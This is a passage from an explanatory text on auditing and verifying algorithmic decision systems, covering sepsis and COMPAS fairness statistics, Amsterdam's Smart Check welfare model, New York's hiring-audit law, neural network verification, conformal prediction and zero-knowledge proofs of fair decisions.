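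*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and the figure fell to 63%. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. The health news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it.

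A model that ranks people well by risk can still give them the wrong probabilities. It is calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a 20% risk of default, about 20% do default, and likewise for other levels of risk. Calibration is not enough on its own, because a model that assigned every applicant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish riskier applicants from safer ones.

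All these figures come from samples, so they have a margin of error. For an error rate p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a lender tests its model on 1,000 cases and finds 80 errors, the error rate is 8%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. Suppose 50 of those cases come from one minority group and the model gets 8 of them wrong. The error rate for that group is 16%, plus or minus 10 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6%, which is below the overall rate, to 26%, which is more than three times the overall rate. The lender cannot tell from this test whether its model treats the group worse, and an applicant from the group cannot use it to prove that it does. The lender would need about 1,300 cases from the group to bring the margin down to 2 points.

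An error rate of 8% is also hard to judge without knowing how often loan officers got similar cases wrong. The figure goes out of date too, because applicants and the economy change while the model stays the same. A deployer relying on it should measure the error rate of the human process before replacing it, and keep measuring the model's afterwards.

### Outcomes nobody observes

Since refused applicants never get the chance to repay, a lender can count its mistakes only among the people it approved. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. It was wrong about 5% of its approvals, but its records cannot show whether it was wrong about none of its 400 refusals, some of them or all of them. Courts have the same problem with bail, since a defendant who stays in jail cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

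To find out how many of the applicants it normally refuses would have repaid, a lender could approve a random sample of them. If it approved 200 and 30 defaulted, the default rate would be 15%, plus or minus 5 points, so about 85% of the people it refuses would probably have repaid.

Refusing the whole group could still be sound business, even though most of its members would have repaid. If the lender earns €500 on a loan that someone repays and loses €5,000 on a default, it needs about 91% of borrowers to repay to break even, and the experiment would cost it €65,000. Whether those refusals count as errors depends on what lenders owe people, which no test can determine.

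### Testing against the wrong target

A test compares the model's output with a label, which is the recorded outcome. If the label is a poor substitute for what matters, a model can pass the test and still do harm.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found the best-known example in a commercial product that affected millions of American patients. Health systems used its risk scores to decide which patients with complex needs would get extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients rated very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

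The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated this as a measure of need. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment, so their costs are higher than those of equally sick minority patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the cost predictions were equally good for both groups. An auditor who compared the prediction errors by race would therefore have found nothing wrong, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* concludes that the model would have passed a conventional validity check.

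Obermeyer and his team found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual illnesses. Fixing it would have raised black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer confirmed the finding on its own data, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health. Black patients had still been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new target reduced that excess illness by 84%.

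A feature attribution would not have revealed much here. It could have faithfully shown a patient that her low medical bills had lowered her score. A single sentence disclosing what the score predicted would have been more useful.

### Which errors count

COMPAS, the secret score used in Loomis's sentencing, has an imperfect label too, because it predicts arrests and the police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime. But the best-known dispute about it is about how to compare errors between groups. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. They had two years of records for 7,214 people and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

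| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share rated medium or high risk (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share rearrested (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows and concluded that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, relied on a comparison like the one in the third row, where a medium or high rating means much the same for both groups.

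Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that no score could provide together. Four quantities are tied to each other by arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the predictive value, and p is the share of the group that gets rearrested. In these data p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a new score had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% for both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. As long as p differs between the groups, an imperfect score with equal predictive value for both must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

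Different rows matter most to different people. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the first row, his chance of getting a bad score anyway. A judge looking at a bad score cares about the third row, how often such scores are right. The formula shows that somebody has to choose between the two, but the formula can't be used to decide which.

ProPublica's data also had a flaw. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters' processing had inflated the rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Others could check this only because ProPublica had published its data.

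People outside the company made these measurements without needing the formula, and the results had some legal effect. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis that summer, it required future reports to warn, among other things, that studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare office tested a readable model more thoroughly than most organizations test the models they deploy. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that they can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and that more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people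 and find real errors in a higher proportion of cases.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves people can read. The model had 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that might stand in for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Any application that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

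In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Reporters later obtained the code and test results, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
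|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second row suggests that the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and the other three suggest the opposite. The last two rows also imply that caseworkers had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data as worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch ones. Because these base rates differed, Chouldechova's conflict was unavoidable. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, so some of the difference could be bias.

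The city decided to equalise the third row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which staff had found an applicant with a non-Western nationality worth investigating, and more weight to those in which they had not. It did the reverse for Western nationalities. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost vanished. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so Amsterdam tried it on real applications between June and August 2023.

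| Who did the screening | Whom they were more likely to flag wrongly |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men and non-Dutch nationals; people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals about equally |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women (22% more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

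The bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

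Chance may partly explain the difference, since the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.6. On those assumptions, the city could not have been sure whether the model treated women worse. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about a year to continue testing.

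The model's readability was useful before it scored anybody. The city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, and dropped some of the inputs it had been considering, including age, after hearing their objections. Reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would evaluate her. But the list of inputs did not include nationality, so nobody could have learned from it that the first model would wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often. The reweighted model's curves were the same when it passed its test and when it failed in the pilot. An applicant could have received the same faithful explanation in both periods, even though the group most likely to suffer from the model's mistakes had changed.

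The measurements also had gaps, because the city found only the biases it tested for. It never tested for bias against parents, but Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants and that reweighting had widened the difference.

The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because an official had to answer to a forum that had figures it could use against him. The project had cost about €535,000. Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

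The official description may still give the public a different impression. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally and assesses applications better than staff do. Both claims were based on tests done before the pilot.

The Participation Council had also raised an objection that better test results would not have answered. It wrote in March 2022 that running every application through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

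### Laws that require testing

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. It sets no minimum accuracy, but makers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. There is no evidence yet of how the article works in practice, because legislators postponed it, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027.

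Testing for racial bias normally requires data on race, which the GDPR restricts. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that, since July 2026, the amending act has provided a broader legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias.

New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use this software must have an independent auditor check it every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 40% of men and 30% of women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law does not set a minimum.

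For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results did not publish them.

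Enforcement was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. New York State's chief auditor, the Comptroller, examined the same audits and found at least 17. In addition, 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. The enforcement agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes, so its record may improve.

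The impact ratio is a narrow measure. An employer that picked candidates at random would get a ratio close to 1, because the audit compares how often each group is selected and doesn't measure whether the right people are chosen. The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so the software at iTutorGroup, which filtered out older applicants, could have passed.

American bank regulators take a broader view of testing, though they recently made their guidance less binding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It divides validation into three parts: checking that the design makes sense, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring the model in use. Under the guidance, independent experts should have enough standing in the bank to force changes, and banks should also validate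 models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

But the guidance states that it contains no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor testing leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative AI. The agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

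This kind of testing was designed mainly to protect banks, not applicants. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences, such as losses or faulty financial reports. A wrongful refusal costs the bank the interest that one customer would have paid, which will hardly show up in its accounts. A bank could therefore follow the Federal Reserve's guidance fully without measuring how many people it refuses by mistake.

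Strict liability, which makes companies pay for injuries whatever their reasons, gives them a financial incentive to test without prescribing how. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say the aim in American product liability law is to make manufacturers inspect and test their products, since they have expertise that consumers lack. Strict liability could work for a diagnostic system that misses a tumour. It would be much harder to apply to the refused loan, because somebody would first have to establish that the refusal was an injury, and nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

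Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in other areas of American law, including employment, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude people of one race or sex can be enough to shift the burden of explanation to the decision-maker. A claimant can then start her case without an explanation, as long as she has the results of the decisions made about everyone else.

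### What auditors need to see

An auditor needs different kinds of access for different questions.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does changing one input change the decision? | Permission to run the model |
| Does the system select one group less often? | Its past decisions and each person's group |
| Does it make more mistakes about one group? | The same, plus what happened to each person |
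| Does it predict the wrong thing? | A second measure of what matters, such as illness |
| Does it still work? | Fresh data from the live system |

Querying the model, which Stewart proposes for people contesting decisions, answers only the first question. The others require records, which are often held by someone other than whoever ordered the audit. In New York, employers are responsible for the audit, but most of them rent their software. According to *Null Compliance*, employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data. The city's rules do not settle how an auditor should get access or what evidence to collect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that they do not settle whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process.

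Data on which demographic groups people belong to can be the hardest to get. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple set of rules to score more than 350,000 students and pick whom to check for fraud. The rules contributed to indirect discrimination. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how auditors tested for it in 2023 using aggregated figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. Another method searched for clusters of similar students without data on origin. The cluster with the most bias contained more students who were in vocational education and lived close to their parents. This second method can show auditors where to look, but its developers do not regard it as a replacement for demographic data.

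ProPublica could study COMPAS because Florida has strong open-records laws. Amsterdam could not legally hand over individual applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports thinks this could be a model for auditing other public systems. Lighthouse found no sign that the city had altered the numbers, but it had to trust the city it was investigating, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. A regulator with the power to inspect the records would be better able to verify the results. The welfare authorities in Rotterdam and France had no comparable results to share, because Rotterdam had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups and France's agency had never audited its model for bias.

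### What a test cannot settle about one person

If the lender's system gets 8% of its decisions wrong, the refused applicant cannot conclude that her own refusal has an 8% chance of being a mistake. She belongs to many groups, such as people who scored 4, people with high debts and people in a new job, and the error rate probably differs between them. The more closely a group resembles her, the fewer people it contains and the wider the margin of error on its error rate. The group that matches her exactly contains only her, and the lender never saw how her loan would have turned out.

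A refused loan applicant can use her bank statement to prove that the lender recorded the wrong debt ratio, even if the system is right 99.9% of the time. A high error rate would not show that her refusal was one of the errors. It also would not show whether the lender followed the procedure the law requires, or who was responsible if it didn't.

Measurements of a system's performance can give someone a reason to ask for a review of their own case. In Idaho, anyone who knew how often reviewers had raised the budgets set by the program had good grounds to suspect a mistake in their own, even if nothing in the letter about it looked wrong. A reviewer then had to look at that person's needs to find out whether the budget was wrong.

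## Proving that a system meets a requirement

A mathematical proof, or formal guarantee, can cover every possible case, not just those somebody has tested, provided that its assumptions hold. Suppose the lender wants to show that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Take two applicants with the same debt ratio and the same time in the job, one of whom earns €10,000 more. Under the formula S = 2I − 5D + Y, the higher earner scores 2 points more, so if the other applicant reaches 5, the higher earner does too. The same argument works for any difference in income and for people the lender has never seen.

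The proof doesn't show that a score of 5 predicts repayment. The lender could have picked its weights at random, and the proof would still work as long as the weight on income was positive.

People can also easily read too much into the property. A new job resets an applicant's years in the job to zero, so a man who scores exactly 5 after one year with his employer could move to a job that pays €2,000 more and be refused. The proof is still correct, because the property only concerns applicants who differ in income and nothing else. But if the lender promised on its website that "earning more can never count against you", he would have thought that moving to a better-paid job couldn't get him refused.

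Doshi-Velez and colleagues call such guarantees a form of perfect accountability, but one available only for the few problems that people can fully formalise. Their example is a lottery, which people can accept as fair because it follows a known process, even though nobody can fully explain its pseudo-random numbers.

### Checking every input in a range

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) reports that aviation and industrial control companies already use formal verification to prove properties of ordinary software. It can also work on a model. For example, among applicants who earn €30,000 to €40,000, have a debt ratio between 0.1 and 0.3 and have been in the job for two to five years, the lowest possible score is 6 − 1.5 + 2 = 6.5. This one calculation proves that the lender approves all such applicants, however many there are.

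A neural network is harder to verify because its units do more than add up their inputs. A typical unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph bends at 0. Suppose z can be anywhere from −1 to 3. A verification program can enclose the graph between two straight lines, such as 0 below and 0.75(z + 1) above, because straight lines are easy to carry through the next layer. The upper line is too high by 0.75 at the bend, and such errors build up from layer to layer. If the worst output these bounds allow is still on the right side of the threshold, the requirement is proved. If not, the program can treat negative and positive values of z separately, since the graph is straight on each side of the bend, but every split can double the work. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified but Private* that the problem is NP-hard, which means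 that no known method is fast in every case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports what these programs can now do. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), probably far more than most credit models have.

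Most of the problems, however, covered only part of the possible inputs, often a small region around one example. A program might have to prove that tiny changes to one photograph cannot change its label. One set required proofs over the whole range of inputs for networks used in control systems, but those networks had only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. Monotonicity, the property in the income example, poses another difficulty because it compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's standard format could not express until 2026. That year, the organisers included 50 monotonicity problems on small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions.

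Proofs can also be hard to get for models trained with verification in mind. One such network classified 85.4% of a set of small photographs correctly, but the winning program could prove for only 60.3% of the set that slight changes would not alter the answer. It ran out of time on another 14.3%, even with more than 15 minutes for each photograph.

The verification programs have bugs too. In a competition, one program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The second-placed program, built mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 in two months, had no recorded errors. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can catch a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample, so a clean record is reassuring but not conclusive. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. Rounding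 is also a problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. An applicant whose exact score is 5 might come out at 4.9999999.

Before a proof can start, someone, normally the developer, has to write down the range of inputs and the property to be proved. The proof covers only applicants within that range, so a lender that proved a property for incomes up to €100,000 has no guarantee about someone who earns €120,000. The guarantee also lapses if the lender retrains the model.

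### Guarantees about how often a prediction is right

Nobody can prove that a particular borrower will repay. A lender could use conformal prediction to get a weaker guarantee, that a set of predicted outcomes will contain the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. The method works with any model of any size. Ladner and colleagues describe one competing program that uses it for networks where exact methods become too slow.

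1. Take 999 past borrowers whose records the model was not trained on and whose outcomes are known.
2. Give each borrower an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. If the model gave repayment an 80% chance, the error score is 0.2 for a borrower who repaid and 0.8 for one who defaulted.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
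4. For a new applicant, list every outcome whose error score would be at most 0.7, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives an applicant an 85% chance of repaying, the list contains only "repays". If it gives her 60%, the list contains both outcomes. In general, with n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the lender takes the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

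P(true outcome is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new applicant's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 900. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but more of the lists will then contain both outcomes, which makes them certain to be correct but useless for predicting the outcome.

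The 90% is an average over everyone. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them belong to a minority.

| | People | True outcome on the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 840 | 93.3% |
| Minority | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The lender has kept its promise, although its lists are wrong for two in five members of the minority. The same problem can arise without a minority group. If 95% of borrowers repay, a lender that lists only "repays" for everybody has 95% coverage but is wrong about every borrower who defaults.

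The lender can fix the first problem by running the procedure separately for each group, which gives 90% coverage within each one. This requires data on who belongs to which group and enough past cases from each. Someone must also define the groups in advance, and may overlook one that is badly served. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful lists with 90% coverage for every possible individual.

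The guarantee assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, which is a strong assumption in lending. A recession can make last year's borrowers a poor guide to this year's. More seriously, the past cases are all people the lender approved, so the guarantee does not extend to people like the refused applicant unless the lender also approves a random sample of such applicants. The lender also usually chooses the error rate, the groups and the past cases, so a regulator learns very little from a claim of "90% coverage" without asking about those choices.

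### Proving that the announced rule was applied

An applicant may accept the lender's rule but suspect that the lender didn't follow it in her case. Kroll and colleagues call what she wants "procedural regularity", meaning that the decision-maker announced its rules in advance and applied them consistently. They propose a way to prove this without revealing the rules.

The scheme relies on cryptographic commitments. The lender runs its formula and a random key through a standard calculation and publishes the short string that comes out. Nobody can recover the formula from the string, and the lender can't later find a different formula that fits it. Without the random key, a competitor could discover a model as simple as the loan formula by trying every plausible set of weights until one produced the same string.

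1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. When it decides a case, it publishes commitments to the applicant's data and to the decision.
3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.
4. If she sues, a court can order the lender to open the commitments and can check that nothing has changed.

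A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In many modern systems, the lender turns the whole calculation into equations between polynomials, and the checker tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so a checker who picks from about 10⁷⁶ points would almost certainly catch a lender that cheated. Random masking keeps the lender's answers from revealing the model's weights.

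This could have helped in two of the disputes described earlier. A proof tied to the assessment that led to CK being refused a phone contract in Austria would have shown which result the agency's rule really produced. In Houston, the software company could have proved, without revealing its code, that the same program produced every teacher's score. The teachers would still have had no way to find errors in the data about their students.

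The same gap affects the refused applicant. If the lender recorded her debt ratio wrongly, the proof is still valid, but she could catch the mistake if the lender gave her the key to the commitment that contains her data. The proof also covers only the calculation, so cryptography can't show why a loan officer overruled the score.

Rules that involve chance, such as a welfare office's random selection of files for inspection, need extra care. Kroll and colleagues cite US state lotteries that an insider defrauded by controlling the random numbers. They propose deriving all the random numbers from one starting value that the decision-maker cannot choose alone, and recording that value so that others can repeat the draw.

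The scheme has to be part of the system's design from the start, because every decision must be reproducible. It also cannot stop the decision-maker from destroying the key or refusing to open a commitment. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what, although it could assume the worst. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies similar tools to a harder case, in which the rules for government access to encrypted data are secret. It proposes public audits of records that officials cannot backdate.

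### Proofs about models that stay secret

A company can use the same cryptography to prove other facts about a hidden model besides that it ran. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a certificate of individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get the same decision. The certificate is a distance, and any record within that distance of the person's own gets the same decision, whatever the values of sensitive inputs such as sex.

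The loan formula shows how odd this measure can be. It doesn't use sex, so the certificate measures only how far someone is from the threshold. Without rescaling the inputs, that distance is 0.18 for the refused applicant, who scores 4, and 0.73 for someone who scores 9. The refused applicant would get a much worse fairness certificate, even though the formula treats men and women identically. A lender couldn't fix this by making every certificate large, because a model whose decision never changes near anybody must approve everyone or refuse everyone.

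*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the difference between two groups' results. The system needs only the model's weights and summary figures about the population, such as each group's average income. Suppose male and female applicants have the same average income and debt ratio, but men have spent 1.5 years longer in their jobs. Under the loan formula, men's average score is 1.5 points higher. For a neural network, the system calculates how much each layer could amplify such differences, which gives an upper limit on the gap instead of its exact size. The summary figures might come from a census, and the guarantee is most likely to fail here, because a lender's applicants may differ from the general population. If the men who applied had spent four years longer in their jobs, the real gap would be 4 points and the proof would still pass every check.

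*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) limits a bank's freedom in explaining its own decisions. The system proves that a LIME explanation came from the model that made the decision, using settings fixed in advance. The bank and the customer each supply a random number for the sampling, so the bank can't keep rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient answer. This removes several of the choices that worried Bordt and colleagues. It does not make LIME a better description of the model, and Yadav, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

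These proofs take much longer to produce than to check. PANDA, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, proves that small changes to one record will not alter the decision.

| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Similar people get the same decision | Two hidden layers, with 8 and 2 units | About 1.2 minutes on average for German credit data |
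| ExpProof | A LIME explanation was computed correctly | Two layers of 16 units, or 5 to 6 decision trees | Up to 1.5 minutes with standard LIME |
| FairZK | The gap between two groups is below a limit | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |
| PANDA | Small changes don't alter one decision | 2.9 million parameters | 3.8 to 5.6 minutes |

A customer can check an ExpProof proof in about a tenth of a second and a PANDA proof in 10 to 14 seconds. The models that such systems can handle have grown much larger since 2024. FairProof could not run on even the smallest digit-recognition network in PANDA's tests. The figures are not directly comparable, though. FairZK handles the largest model because it proves one statement about the whole population and never runs the model on an individual's record. PANDA's times were measured without the zero-knowledge feature, which its developers expect to add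 only a small constant factor. Both PANDA and ExpProof also work on a copy of the model with rounded numbers, so a lender would have to use that copy for its actual decisions.

Proving the outputs of language models takes far more computation. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that took 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove a single output of a model with 13 billion parameters. A bank might accept that for a disputed mortgage but would be unlikely to accept it for every application.

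### Choosing what to prove

The loan formula passes one fairness test because changing an applicant's sex never changes her score, but it fails another if men have spent longer in their jobs. A lender could choose the first test and truthfully advertise a mathematical proof of fairness, just as it could choose a flattering explanation. Cryptography makes the choice look more authoritative without improving it. Chouldechova's formula also shows that some fairness requirements cannot all be met at once, so a lender that proves it meets one may have proved that it violates another.

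Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that verification shows only that software matches its specification, which may be incomplete, unlawful or bad policy. They also see an advantage in having to write a specification, because it forces people to discuss what a rule should do before applying it. This argument is persuasive for public bodies. An agency that had to state "no group's rate of wrongful investigation may exceed another's by more than two percentage points" would expose a choice that a council could debate. It would also soon discover that nobody can prove a system meets that requirement without knowing who will apply.

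Some legal requirements are easy to state formally. A regulator could require proof that a model never reads a forbidden input, that higher income never counts against an applicant when everything else is equal, and that every applicant faced the same rule. For a scorecard, the first two take minutes to prove by hand. Other requirements are hard to formalize. The Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to information that is "necessary and proportionate", and no formula captures how a court would interpret those words in a particular case.

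Regulators have taken some interest in formal methods. In 2023 the EU's aviation safety agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace wrote a technical report on using them for machine learning (cited by Ladner and colleagues). But no court or regulator seems yet to have relied on a formal guarantee to settle a dispute about someone's credit, job or benefits. The first judge to receive one will probably need an expert to explain which property the company proved, and the person challenging the decision will need their own expert to identify what the proof doesn't cover.

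## Whether a reliable system still owes people reasons

Suppose the lender tested its model thoroughly, found that it made fewer mistakes than any loan officer, and proved that it applied the same rule to everyone. Some philosophers think the lender would then owe the refused applicant no explanation. Others think it would still owe reasons to her, or to the public. Relying on results alone is easiest to defend in medicine, so much of the argument starts there.

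### The case for reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has steadied people's moods for half a century, and nobody is sure why. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that when people understand little about the causes of a disease, testing whether a treatment works matters more than explaining how it works. A convincing explanation can even do harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

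On this view, a hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate one will miss diseases it could have caught. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability partly on the ground that clinicians may prefer it to greater accuracy, but a patient whose disease they missed might not consider their preference a good enough reason.

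London wants regulators to restrict each system to tasks it has been tested on, and to require trials against the usual care. One of his examples is a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. London argues that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. This is right, but somebody has to notice the problem before the hospital starts sending asthma patients home, and being able to read the model's weight on asthma is one way to notice it.

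Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a more general version in 2021, called computational reliabilism. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that they require more than a good test score and also consider how people built and maintained the system, and what experts know about the subject. A system that claimed to detect criminals from photographs of faces might do well in a test and still fail this standard, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

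Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, which they can achieve in other ways. A reliable process can justify believing a result, and statistics on outcomes can reveal discrimination. Amsterdam's tests support her point about discrimination. She is less convincing about what doctors should do when they disagree with a model. Krishnan thinks it is enough for them to know which features the model considered, but Buijsman points out that showing people such lists has hardly improved their decisions in experiments.

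Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to requiring explanations from every AI system, since it is particular decisions that need explaining, not whoever or whatever made them. The catch, he argues, is that when a decision does need explaining, people can check that a model relied on acceptable considerations only if they already know which ones are acceptable, and then they don't need machine learning. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that a law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores without knowing how to combine them. Similarly, everyone might accept that income, debt and time in the job are relevant to a lending decision, but the lender would still need data to decide how to weight them.

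### Reasons a person can use

Kate Vredenburgh begins *The Right to Explanation* (2022) with Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without ever being told the charge. Even if the court had been right about him, he could not have known how to obey its rules or defend himself. He lacked what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to influence the rules, plan one's life around them and challenge mistakes. She thinks people have a right to explanations from institutions that hold power over them and that they cannot reasonably avoid.

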